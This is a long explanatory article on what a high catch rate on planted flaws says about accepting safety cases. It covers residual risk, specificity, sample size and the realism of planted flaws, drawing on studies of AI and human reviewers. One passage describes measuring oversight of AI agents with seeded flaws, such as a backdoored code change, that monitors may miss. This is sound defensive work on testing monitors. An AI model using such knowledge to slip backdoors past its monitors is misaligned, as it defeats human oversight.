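# What a high catch rate on planted flaws shows, and does not show, about accepting a safety case

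## Safety cases, their reviewers and the planted-flaw test

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. This definition follows one from the UK Ministry of Defence, but the practice is older. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and aerospace firms have since adopted it. Some developers of the most capable AI systems have done so more recently, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies. Engineers also use the wider term "assurance case", which covers the same kind of argument about security or reliability.

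A safety case differs from a collection of test results because it includes an argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence that the arguments are true, and a scope within which all this holds. A developer who submits only passed tests or a checklist of good practices has not yet made a safety case, because someone still has to explain why those tests or practices are enough.

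*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) uses part of a safety case for a small drone. The claim is that the drone's battery has enough charge to complete its mission. Suppose (these details are invented) that the evidence is a battery monitor reading of 90% at take-off and a set of trial flights that used 60%. The argument is that the drone starts with more charge than the mission needs, so the charge will last. An analyst then objects that the monitor may be out of calibration. Engineers call such an objection a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt that the claim follows. If nobody has checked the monitor, the reading no longer supports the claim, and the case has a flaw.

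### Safe, sound and accepted

Three different things can be true in the drone example. The drone may be safe, in that its battery holds enough charge. Its safety case may be sound, meaning that the evidence and reasoning support the main claim. And someone may have accepted the case, having decided that it is good enough to act on.

A system can be safe even when its safety case is unsound. If a drone's case relies on a battery monitor that is out of calibration, but the battery happens to be full, the flight goes well and nobody learns that the argument was bad. A well-argued case can also precede a failure that no reasonable analyst would have foreseen, because the evidence supports the safety claim without making it certain. A good safety record is therefore weak evidence about how well reviewers judged the cases, since they may have accepted poor arguments for systems that were safe anyway.

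Safety engineers worry most about accepting an unsound safety case. Gohar and Lutz cite a major aviation accident in which a minimum-safe-altitude warning system failed. Earlier work traced that failure to incomplete and flawed reasoning in the safety case. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics' argument that safety cases can give false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. Recent, careful work can have flaws too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an incomplete top claim and unresolved defeaters, among other problems, in DeepMind's case.

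Who accepts a safety case varies by industry. Typically the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a company board, regulator or other decision-maker decides whether to accept it. Sometimes the regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. The usual standard for acceptance is that a case has no major flaws in its reasoning and no major weaknesses in its evidence. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) takes this standard from earlier work by the safety engineer Tim Kelly.

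That standard is hard to apply. An air traffic control case can run past 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers usually know the system less well than its developers do, and they may have to find the argument in the paperwork before they can criticise it. Faced with this much work, some check the presentation instead. It is therefore reasonable to ask for evidence that a given reviewer would notice a broken case.

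### How a planted-flaw test works

In a planted-flaw test, a tester deliberately puts a known flaw into each of several safety cases, gives them to reviewers and counts how many of the cases they reject. Such a flaw is called a planted flaw, or a seeded flaw by some authors. A natural flaw is one that the case's own authors made, knowingly or not. Planting flaws is useful because the tester knows the right answer beforehand, which almost nobody does with an ordinary submission.

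The tester first chooses base cases, which should be as close to sound as possible. If a base case already contains a serious natural flaw, a reviewer may reject it for that flaw and receive credit for catching a planted flaw they missed. A deep audit, which is a long independent examination of each base case, reduces this problem but does not fully remove it.

Next the tester writes the flaws. They should cover several classes, such as a missing hazard, an unsupported inference or evidence from the wrong setting. Each flaw has to break the support for the main claim, so a misnumbered heading does not count. People other than the flaw's author need to check this. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can spot methodological errors in machine-learning experiments, has a good procedure to copy. The researchers injected realistic flaws into experiment designs from published papers.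 Human validators then saw the original and altered designs side by side, without being told which was which, and chose the sounder one. The researchers revealed the flaw only after that choice, and the validators judged it valid, ambiguous or invalid.

To plant the calibration flaw in the drone's case, a tester would have to remove the calibration certificate and every later sentence that relies on it. Otherwise the reviewer could find the flaw by noticing a reference to the missing certificate, and the test would measure proofreading. Planting only one flaw per case keeps the scoring simple.

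The review should be blind, meaning that reviewers do not know which cases the tester has altered or what kinds of flaw to expect. It helps to mix in unaltered cases and to keep the deadline, paperwork and stakes the same as in an ordinary review.

Planted-flaw tests differ in what they count as a catch. Some count any rejection of the flawed case, while others require the reviewer to name the flaw. Requiring the name is a stricter test of understanding, because a reviewer can reject a case for a bad reason, but it can also undercount the flaws the reviewer noticed. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 scientific papers with one injected error each, and counted a detection only if the error appeared among the weaknesses in the final review. The best system detected 27% of the errors. Some of its misses were errors that it had recorded in its working log but left out of the review.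 Rejection is the outcome that matters for an acceptance decision, so "catch" below means that the reviewer rejected the flawed case.

The tester must also avoid counting repeated reviews as independent tests, because they add little if the reviewer gives the same answer every time. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers planted flaws in 24 models that predict medical outcomes, for instance by reversing the effect of a risk factor. A language model then looked for problems by querying the prediction models, without seeing their inner workings. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. But the three runs on each prediction model always agreed, so the researchers treated the sample as 24 and gave a 95% interval of 80% to 99%.

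### What the counts mean

Every reviewed case falls into one of four cells, according to whether it is sound and what the reviewer decided.

| | Unsound case | Sound case |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects | a: flaw caught | b: false alarm |
| Reviewer accepts | c: flaw missed | d: correct acceptance |

The catch rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of flawed cases that the reviewer rejects, a / (a + c). Specificity is the share of sound cases that the reviewer accepts, d / (b + d), and one minus specificity is the false alarm rate. The catch rate and specificity come from different columns, so neither can be inferred from the other. For example, a reviewer who rejects every case has a perfect catch rate and a specificity of zero.

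The base rate is the share of submitted cases that are unsound, (a + c) / (a + b + c + d). The formula works only when the table holds ordinary submissions. In a planted-flaw test, the tester decides how many flawed and unflawed cases to include, so the share of flawed cases in the test can't be used to estimate the base rate.

Suppose a review board receives 60 different safety cases, each with one planted flaw, and rejects 57 and accepts 3. In the table, a is 57 and c is 3, so the board's catch rate on planted flaws is 57 / 60, or 95%. The usual 95% interval runs from about 86% to 99%. How the board treats sound cases is unknown, so b and d are blank. The base rate among its ordinary submissions is also unknown.

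The board's defenders draw a natural conclusion: it catches 95% of flaws, so what it accepts is sound.

This argument is stronger than it may look, provided that experts wrote the 60 flaws, other experts confirmed that each one breaks its case, and board members worked blind and at their usual pace. A board that approves documents without scrutinizing them, a failing Feakins and colleagues discuss as "paper safety", would have let nearly all 60 through. Luck is not a plausible explanation either, because even at the bottom of the interval the board stops about six flawed cases in seven. If the board does as well on natural flaws as it did on planted ones, only one unsound case in twenty gets past it, so no more than about one submission in twenty should end up both unsound and accepted, however bad the submissions are.

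The alternatives to planted flaws are also poor. Accident records arrive late and, as the drone with the lucky battery illustrates, do not separate good reviewing from luck. Credentials and years of experience measure reviewing skill only indirectly. This helps explain why people who need to measure oversight use planted flaws. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), for example, proposes measuring the review of AI agents' work by the share of deliberately seeded flaws, such as a backdoored code change, that neither AI monitors nor human staff identify.

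So a decision-maker should take the 95% seriously. But the defenders' sentence goes beyond that result in two ways. It extends a score on planted flaws to flaws in general. It also uses a share of the flawed cases to draw a conclusion about the accepted cases, which include every sound case the board let through. The decision-maker wants to know the residual risk of acceptance, which is the probability that a case is unsound given that the board accepted it. In the table that is c / (c + d), and d is one of the blanks.

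### Language models as reviewers

The reviewer can be a large language model instead of a human board. Several research groups have tried this because safety cases are long and slow to review, but they have published much less than a catch rate.

The most direct attempt is by Yu and colleagues, from November 2025. They gave four assurance cases, including one for a drug infusion pump and one for part of Baidu's self-driving software, to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models came out between May 2024 and May 2025 and are old by late-2026 standards. Each model reviewed each case five times for every combination of four criteria and three prompt styles, which produced 960 reviews. One assessor rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when its prompt contained a worked example and step-by-step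 instructions.

Those ratings measure how good a review looks to an expert, not how often it is wrong. Yu and colleagues explain that companies keep real cases private, so there was no public answer key for computing precision or recall. A review can be coherent and informative about five small matters and still miss the one that invalidates the case.

Some of their examples do show errors in both directions. The infusion pump case contained natural clerical flaws, such as two different claims with the same label. The models consistently found at least half of the duplicated labels but not all, and they sometimes missed claims that had no support. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that a claim lacked evidence when the evidence was there, apparently because of a duplicate label. That is a false alarm about part of the case, though not necessarily a wrong verdict on the whole.

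Graydon and Lehman's *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), written for NASA, reviewed the broader evidence. It found 14 works on language models and assurance cases, eight of which described a study of efficacy. Some of these studies tested a model's knowledge of notation, and others checked whether it could reproduce an argument or a list of defeaters that humans had already written. Graydon and Lehman objected that the human-written examples were small and came from papers older than the models' training cut-offs, so a model might have been reproducing its training data. They concluded that nobody had demonstrated efficacy and that the tools remained "experimental". They also noted that supervising a model's review is a different task from reviewing, and that we do not know how well people do it, a point that proposals for human oversight tend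 to omit.

The drone study comes closest to providing a catch rate. Gohar and Lutz gave GPT-3.5, a model already dated in 2024, claims from the drone's safety case and from a much larger one for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. In both, it fully matched more than half of the defeaters that human analysts had listed and completely missed fewer than 15%. It tended to miss defeaters that questioned an assumption behind the claim. But an assistant that lists objections to everything will match many of the right ones, and this model was told to find objections to one claim at a time. It never had to accept or reject a whole case.

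Other studies measured whether such lists help. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger (2025) reported that practitioners added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases. This is encouraging for a drafting aid, but it does not show how many serious flaws both the people and the model missed. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) tried ChatGPT and Gemini Pro on a single project report. The models found the class of the defeater he considered most important, but not the defeater itself. He suggested that the field consider building benchmarks.

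As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of language models on whole safety cases with planted flaws. Newer work addresses other tasks. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026), for example, covers predicting missing links in a case and telling human-written cases from machine-written ones. Both may help a reviewer, but neither gives the probability that a reviewer will accept a broken argument.

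## Calculating the chance that an accepted case is unsound

In the running example, the invented review board rejected 57 of 60 cases with planted flaws. Calculating the chance that a case it accepts is unsound requires three rates: the catch rate on natural flaws (s), the specificity (c) and the base rate (b). From here on, these letters stand for the rates, not the cells of the four-way table. A planted-flaw test can at best estimate s. Measuring c requires sound cases, and estimating b requires deep audits of ordinary submissions.

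Suppose that s is 95%, c is 90% and b is 10%, and that the board receives 1,000 submissions. Then 100 of them are unsound, and the board rejects 95 and accepts 5. The other 900 are sound, and it accepts 810. So 5 of the 815 accepted cases, or 0.6%, are unsound.

In symbols, the share of submissions that are unsound and accepted is b(1 − s), and the share that are sound and accepted is (1 − b)c. The residual risk is the first divided by the sum of the two:

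residual risk = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)c]

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability. The catch rate describes how often the board rejects unsound cases, but the decision-maker wants to know how often accepted cases are unsound. Doctors use the same calculation to work out how likely a patient is to be ill despite a negative blood test.

### The same catch rate with different submissions

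The first table holds the board's s at 95% and c at 90%, and varies only the quality of the cases people submit.

| Base rate | Unsound and accepted, per 1,000 | Sound and accepted, per 1,000 | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 810 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 25 | 450 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 45 | 90 | 33% |

The board is equally skilled in every row, but the chance that an accepted case is unsound varies widely with the base rate. With a base rate of 90%, 45 of 1,000 submissions are both unsound and accepted, which is fewer than one in twenty. But the board accepts only 135 cases in total, so one accepted case in three is unsound.

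The second table holds s at 95% and the base rate at 50%, and varies the specificity.

| Specificity | Unsound and accepted, per 1,000 | Sound and accepted, per 1,000 | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 | 450 | 5.3% |
| 50% | 25 | 250 | 9.1% |
| 5% | 25 | 25 | 50% |

The reviewer in the last row rejects 95% of all cases, sound or unsound. Rolling a twenty-sided die for each case and accepting only on a 20 would have the same effect, and on average it would match the board's score on planted flaws. Half of the cases this reviewer accepts are unsound, the same share as among the submissions, so its acceptance gives no information about whether a case is sound.

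Real reviewers can come fairly close to this. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, 50 real conference submissions and 50 fabricated papers, and asked it only to look for fabrication. It flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones. It therefore passed one fabricated paper and eight real ones, so a paper it passed had a one in nine chance of being fabricated. Its catch rate was higher than the board's, but at the same base rate of 50%, its residual risk was about twice that of a board with a specificity of 90%.

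The formula is easier to use with odds, the probability that a case is unsound divided by the probability that it is sound:

odds after acceptance = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − s) / c]

If s is 95% and c is 90%, the second factor is 1/18, so acceptance divides the odds that the case is unsound by 18, whatever they were before. If c equals 1 − s, as it does for the die, the factor is 1 and acceptance leaves the odds unchanged.

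A decision-maker can also start from the residual risk they will tolerate and calculate the highest base rate that would meet it. If they will tolerate a 1% risk, and the board's acceptance reduces the odds that a case is unsound 18-fold, that acceptance is enough by itself only if no more than about 15% of submissions are unsound.

### What counts as a catch

The s in the formula is a rejection rate, but a reviewer can name the planted flaw and still accept the case, or reject the case without noticing the flaw. Research on language models shows how weakly noticing a flaw can be related to reaching the right outcome.

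Jiang and colleagues found that AI reviewers who raised an integrity concern about a fabricated paper often still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. A tester who counted these concerns as rejections would overstate s.

*ProReviewer* could lose a flaw even earlier. This system keeps a log of claims, questions and notes while it reads a paper, and builds its review from the log. Its developers tested it on papers with three kinds of planted error, taken from an existing dataset, and then examined 50 misses of each kind. When the planted error was a conclusion that the results did not support, in 44% of the misses the log had recorded the inconsistency but the final review listed other weaknesses, such as missing baselines. These are still misses for a decision-maker who reads only the review, but fixing them requires better selection of what goes into it. When the planted error was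 an altered result, about half of the misses occurred because the system had not re-checked the number against its table or figure, and better selection would not have helped. A human board's working notes are worth keeping because they can also show whether a missed flaw was noticed and left out or never noticed.

The outcome can also be right when nobody has named the flaw. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), language models acted as judges in court cases where counsel had made a planted error. They adopted the error in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but they explicitly corrected it in just 9%, or 25% when their instructions spelled out that duty. The low adoption rate does not show that the models checked the record, because they may have remembered the case.

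A little algebra shows why the reason for a rejection matters. Let r be the chance that a reviewer rejects an unsound case because of its real flaw. Let w be the chance that the reviewer rejects a case for some bad reason, and assume that this is equally likely for sound and unsound cases and independent of noticing the flaw. An unsound case gets through only if neither thing happens, so 1 − s = (1 − r)(1 − w). A sound case gets through if the reviewer finds no bad reason to reject it, so c = 1 − w. The factor that multiplies the odds is then

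(1 − s) / c = 1 − r

Bad reasons raise the catch rate, but they lower the specificity by just enough to make acceptance no more informative. In the second table, r is about 94% in the top row, 90% in the middle row and zero in the bottom row, while s stays at 95%. The assumption is not exactly true, since careless authors probably produce both real flaws and irritating paperwork, but it is a reasonable first approximation.

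So a tester needs to tell a rejection caused by the flaw from one that would have happened anyway. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models to check whether an answer cited a document that a newer one had replaced. A model got credit only if it gave replacement as the reason. The researchers also included matched answers that were correct, such as one that cited the same document on a date before the replacement existed. In a pilot, these correct answers exposed an open model that flagged almost every citation of an older document, whether or not the replacement existed yet, and that would have looked excellent if tested only on faulty answers.

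In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) compared reviews of the original paper with reviews of the flawed version, looking at the overall score, the tone and the number of remarks about soundness. They did not require a review to name the flaw, because they reasoned that a review weighs many things and cannot mention every problem. Planted flaws in reasoning had no significantly greater effect than harmless edits to spelling or layout. *ProReviewer* later reused the planted errors. The models are now old, but the comparison is still a good one, because a reviewer who rejects both versions of a case for the same reason has not shown that the flaw affected the decision.

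For an acceptance decision, the tester should mainly count rejections, and record separately whether the stated reasons include the planted flaw. The tester should decide how to count ambiguous verdicts before the test begins. "Accept with conditions" should count as a rejection only if the conditions force the developer to repair the flaw before the system goes into use. If a reviewer rejects a case because of a serious natural flaw that the tester had overlooked, the tester should exclude the case and report the exclusion. The tester also needs a rule for missing verdicts. Shah and colleagues always counted an unreadable reply against the model, as a miss if the answer was faulty and as a false alarm if it was correct.

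Deciding whether a stated reason matches the planted flaw takes judgment, and the judge can be wrong. *ProReviewer* used a language model for this and checked 50 of the model's decisions against human annotations. The model's precision was 0.88, so about one in eight of the detections it credited was wrong. A typical mistake was to treat a generic request to discuss generalizability as if it had identified an unsupported claim.

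Specificity needs the same care, because published "false-positive rates" often measure something different. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) report a rate of 2.8% for their own system, Skepthical, on astrophysics papers. This means that three of its 106 flags on clean papers were clearly false. Those three flags may have fallen on as many as three of the 15 clean papers, or 20%. Neither figure is one minus c, because the study did not test whether Skepthical would have rejected each paper.

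### How precise a count of 60 is

Even with perfect scoring, 60 cases is a small sample. A board with a true catch rate of 86% would catch 57 or more of the 60 about once in forty tests, and a board with a true rate of 99% would catch 57 or fewer about as rarely. Those two rates are the ends of the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate of a board that catches 57 out of 60.

The textbook formula, which takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives a different interval, from 89.5% to 100.5%. The upper end is impossible and the lower end is too high. The formula relies on a normal approximation that works poorly for small samples and for rates near 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. An exact binomial interval, which most statistics software can compute, avoids the problem.

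Uncertainty about the catch rate makes the residual risk uncertain too. Suppose the base rate is 50%, the specificity is 90% and, generously, the board catches natural flaws as often as planted ones. The residual risk is then about 1% if the true catch rate is 99%, and about 13% if it is 86%. The single figure of 5.3% does not show this range, which would be wider still if it allowed for errors in b and c.

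Sometimes a decision-maker wants to show that the true catch rate is at least 95%, which is harder than observing 95% in a test. Showing this with 95% confidence takes at least 59 cases, and the board must catch them all. A board whose true rate was exactly 95% would catch 59 in a row with probability 0.95^59, or 4.8%. For 58 in a row the probability is 5.1%, just above the 5% limit. One miss raises the number of cases needed to 93, two misses raise it to 124, and three raise it to 153. The illustrative board missed three, so it would have needed a test two and a half times as large.

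These numbers hold only if the tester fixes the number of cases beforehand. Adding cases until the result looks good enough makes a good result by luck more likely. Higher standards also require many more cases, and showing a catch rate of at least 99% takes 299 catches in a row. A good overall score is weak evidence about any one flaw class. Ten catches out of ten in a class show, with the same confidence, only that the rate for that class is above about 74%.

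### Several flaws in one case

Sound base cases take a lot of work to find and audit, so a tester may be tempted to plant four flaws in each of 15 cases and count them as 60 trials.

The first problem is that any one of the four flaws is enough for a reviewer to reject a case. Suppose a reviewer notices each flaw only half the time, independently of the others. The chance of missing all four is 1 in 16, so the reviewer would reject 94% of these cases, but only half of cases with a single flaw.

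Scoring each flaw separately avoids that inflation, but the reviewer still encounters the flaws in a single reading of the same case. A reviewer who is tired or doesn't know the technology is likely to miss all four, while one who finds a flaw may become suspicious and find the rest. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the effect of such grouping as a sliding scale, from every item counting in full when results within a group are unrelated to the whole group counting as one observation when they always agree.

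Under a standard approximation, if N flaws come in groups of m and the correlation between results in the same group is ρ, the test is about as informative as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent trials. For 60 flaws in groups of four, that is about 32 trials if the correlation is 0.3, and 15 if it is 1.

How much this matters varies by reviewer. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 12 errors in each paper, four in each of three copies, and calculated their intervals by resampling whole papers. Claude Opus 4.7 with a long, detailed prompt detected 53% of the errors in astrophysics papers, give or take 9 percentage points. Treating the errors as independent would have given a margin of roughly 7.5 points. For Skepthical, which detected 71%, the interval was no wider than independence would imply. A tester can't know in advance whether a reviewer's interval will be wider than that.

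The researchers also worried that a blatant error might distract a reviewer from a subtle one in the same copy. They found that the severity of the other errors had no measurable effect. They could not test whether the mere presence of other errors matters, because they lacked the resources to use copies with a single error each.

Repeated reviews of the same case create the same dependence, and accounting for it can overturn a result. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, planted defects in eight pieces of code and had AI systems review each one three times. Reviewing in two passes found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, against 14 of 24 for a single pass. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But in most sets of three, the runs either all found the defect or all missed it. Counted by case, two passes did better on five, worse on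 none and the same on three. If neither method were better, all five cases that differed would go the same way about 6% of the time, so Kwon withdrew the claim of a difference. Kwon estimated that settling the question would take 12 to 25 cases. More runs on the same eight would not have been enough.

A tester who must reuse cases should calculate the interval by resampling whole cases, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does for language-model tests. The illustrative board's 60 different cases with one flaw each are better, though they may not be fully independent either. If one engineer wrote ten of the flaws, a board member who has learned to recognise that engineer's habits may catch all ten.

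## Checking whether planted flaws are as hard to catch as real ones

The board caught 95% of the planted flaws, but it might not catch natural flaws at the same rate, and one engineer's recognisable habits are only one reason why.

Even if the tester plants flaws of every class that real authors produce, the score could still be wrong for natural flaws in those classes. It may be too high because the planted flaws are cruder than real ones, the editing leaves traces in the text, or the test contains too many flaws of an easy class. It may also be too low, because a tester who works hard at being subtle may write flaws that are harder to catch than anything a developer would submit.

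### Correcting for the mix of flaws

The mix of error types is the easiest of these to correct. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) injected errors into research papers from eight fields and counted how many of them AI review systems found. The best combination, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors in 24 papers. It caught 85.2% of errors in experimental design or analysis, 83.3% of false claims and 70.0% of faulty arguments, but only 47.3% of small mathematical edits such as a flipped sign. The overall catch rate therefore depends on how many errors of each type the researchers injected.

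To correct for this, a tester multiplies the catch rate for each class by that class's share of natural flaws, and adds up the results. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the natural shares, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the catch rates, then

reweighted catch rate = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … = Σ pₖsₖ

OpenAIReview's reweighted catch rate depends on the assumed mix of real errors, as two invented mixes show. If half of all real errors were small mathematical slips, 20% were false claims, 20% were faulty arguments and 10% were experimental, the rate would be 63%. If half were experimental, 30% were false claims, 10% were small mathematical slips and 10% were faulty arguments, the same system's rate would be 79%.

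The obvious source for the natural share of each class of flaw is a record of past flaws, such as audit reports, incident investigations and regulators' rejection letters. Such records are biased towards the classes that people find easily. If two classes are equally common but reviewers catch 90% of one and 45% of the other, the first will appear twice as often in the reviewers' records. A tester who uses those shares unadjusted will give too much weight to the classes that reviewers catch most often.

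Reweighting can also make an estimate much less precise. If a class accounts for half of natural flaws but the tester planted only ten examples of it, half of the weight in the final estimate rests on ten reviews. It is better to find out first how common each class is among natural flaws, then plant flaws in roughly those proportions.

Even if the share of each class is exactly right, the formula is accurate only if planted and natural flaws of the same class are equally hard to catch. But one class can include both easy and hard flaws. "Evidence from the wrong setting" covers a drone safety case that relies on flights of a different drone, and one that relies on flights of the right drone in slightly warmer weather than it will meet in service. A tester who plants only the first kind will measure a high catch rate for the class, and reweighting between classes will not correct it.

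### Cruder flaws and traces of editing

Doctors call this problem spectrum bias. A diagnostic test looks better when the patients in the study are clear-cut cases. Lachs and colleagues (1992), in *Spectrum Bias in the Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*, studied a dipstick test for urinary tract infection in 366 patients. The dipstick detected 92% of infections among patients whose symptoms had already made doctors think an infection likely, and 56% among the rest.

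How studies choose patients can make diagnostic tests look more accurate than they are across a whole literature. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer et al., 1999) compared studies that recruited people known to have a disease and a separate control group with studies of the people doctors would ordinarily test. The first kind reported a diagnostic odds ratio three times as high. That ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. At a specificity of 90%, tripling the ratio would raise a detection rate of 80% to 92%. A planted-flaw test resembles the first kind of study, since the tester starts with safety cases believed to be sound and makes some of them definitely unsound.

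*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested the same AI system for reviewing technical arguments on both planted and natural errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro mapped how the claims, evidence and methods in each of 257 AI conference papers supported one another, and the researchers measured a point's importance by its distance from a main claim on this map. For each distance, GPT-4.1 then rewrote a passage to contradict a point that far from a main claim. This produced 1,164 altered papers, each with one contradiction.

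In their system, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, reads a paper in three increasingly detailed passes before writing a review. The researchers generated four reviews of each altered paper and counted the contradiction as caught if any of the four identified it. The system caught 73% of the contradictions of a main claim, 47% of those one step away and 41% of all 1,164. With a single review, it caught 61% of the most central ones and 28% overall.

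The natural errors came from 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn from a preprint server, with a note giving the reason. The system's reviews identified the exact problem given in the note for 16% of these papers, and the same or a similar problem for 26%.

A fall from 73% to 16% or 26% looks like strong evidence that planted errors are much easier, but other things changed as well:

- Half of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and only 31 were in computer science, whereas the researchers had designed the system for machine-learning papers.
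- Many were long. Under the lenient rule, the system caught 32% of the errors in papers of up to ten pages, but 14% in papers of 21 to 30 pages.
- Some notes were vague. One said only that Lemma 9 had a flaw. The system's review had questioned the correctness of Lemma 9, but the strict rule did not count this as a match.
- A withdrawn paper may have serious errors that its note does not mention, so a review could find a fatal problem and still count as a miss.

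The comparison is closest to fair for computer science papers of up to ten pages. The system matched the note in six of these nine papers (67%) under the lenient rule, which is close to its score on the most central planted errors, but in only two under the strict rule. Nine papers are far too few to settle the matter, since the 95% interval for six out of nine runs from about 30% to 93%. The study shows that a score on planted errors can be a very poor guide to a score on natural ones, but it can't show how much of the gap is due to planting.

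Human ratings give more direct evidence that some of the planted errors were crude. Raters judged that 34% of a set of 50 did not flow naturally from the surrounding sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. In one example, the original paper presented a way for an image model to defend itself against manipulated inputs without retraining or outside help. The altered version said the model could not do this, which contradicted the paper's own method. Teo and colleagues accept that such errors may be easier to spot than genuine ones.

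Real flaws tend to be more consistent with the rest of the document than planted ones, because the author believes them. A developer who overlooks a hazard will leave it out of the hazard list, the test plan and the argument. Someone who plants a flaw by deleting the same hazard from the list may leave behind a test that makes sense only if the hazard exists. Reviewers who catch the planted flaw by noticing that test may have no way to catch the real one.

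To check for such traces before the board sees any cases, a tester can show people who know nothing about the technology an original passage and an altered one, and ask them to pick the altered one. If they do much better than chance, the editing is visible. The tester can also include some cases with harmless edits made by the same process as the flaws, as Dycke and Gurevych did with research papers. If the board rejects these more often than untouched cases, it is reacting to the editing.

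### Flaws written by language models

Writing good flaws by hand is slow, so testers increasingly use language models. Nguyen and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to write their planted errors and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to filter out any that were trivial or not really errors. They warn that these models may share biases with the models under test. If so, the planted errors would tend to be ones that language models notice, and the 71.6% would overstate how well the system finds the errors that matter to human experts.

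They manually audited 40 of the injected errors and judged 33 to be genuine, two not to be errors and five ambiguous. The audit does not remove the worry, because a genuine error can still be unlike the errors researchers make.

Filtering can make planted flaws harder to catch. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each insert errors that would invalidate a paper's key claims. They then asked each model to find its own errors in the altered papers, and discarded the ones it found. After this and some earlier filters, 39% of Gemini's errors remained and only 7% of GPT-5's. The final benchmark has 713 papers with one error each. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors when it could name up to ten suspicious passages. Its first choice was right only 9% of the time.

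The scores also depended on which model wrote the errors. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1, which wrote none of them, found 39% of the errors Gemini wrote and 28% of those GPT-5 wrote. The other four models also did worse on GPT-5's errors. Xi and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-5 writes subtler errors or removes more of the easy ones.

A difficult benchmark is not necessarily a realistic one. A filter of this kind has some justification, since real authors do try to remove the errors they can see. But no one has shown that the errors left after GPT-5 has searched a paper for its own errors are as hard to catch as those left after an author has proofread one. The reported catch rate could therefore be too low if the tester uses the filter, or too high if the tester omits it.

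For a human board, the shared biases of language models matter less, but flaws from a single source are still a narrow sample. It makes sense to have several people write the flaws, including some who have worked on real cases that failed, and to report the catch rate separately for each writer. Large differences between these rates would mean the overall rate depends heavily on who wrote the flaws.

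### What software testers have learned

Software engineers have studied this question for decades, because they use planted faults to judge test suites, which are collections of automatic checks that a program should pass. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a deleted statement or a plus sign replaced by a minus sign. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one check, which is the test suite's catch rate on planted faults.

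The best evidence that planted faults can be good stand-ins for real ones comes from *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (2005). Andrews, Briand and Labiche took a European Space Agency program with 38 known real faults, drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 checks each, and measured what share of the real and planted faults each suite caught. The median catch rate was 76% for real faults and 75% for planted ones.

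They also examined seven smaller programs in which experienced engineers had planted faults by hand, trying to make them realistic. The test suites caught fewer of these faults than of the mutants, by 22 percentage points on average. Since mutants had been about as hard to catch as real faults in the space program, Andrews and colleagues concluded that the hand-planted faults were probably harder to catch than real ones. A catch rate based on hand-planted faults would then be lower than the rate for real ones.

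This is the opposite of what one might expect from the withdrawn papers. The people who created the hand-planted faults had thrown away about 38% of their original set because too many checks caught them, and another 18% because too few did. The faults may have been hard to catch more because of this selection than because they were planted by hand. The comparison is also indirect, because no program in the study had both real and hand-planted faults.

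Other planted faults have turned out to be too easy to catch. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) found that test suites caught an average of 60% of the faults supplied with programs in a widely used repository. The researchers considered this too high for a demanding test and replaced the faults with mutants. Their decision doesn't show that the supplied faults were easier to catch than real ones, but it does show how freely testers choose the difficulty.

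In a larger study, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined whether catching mutants is correlated with catching real faults. They collected 357 real faults from five Java programs and, for each one, compared the developers' test suite with and without a check that exposed the fault. For 73% of the faults, adding the check also caught at least one more mutant. Test suites with higher mutation scores were also more likely to catch real faults, even after allowing for how much of the code each suite ran.

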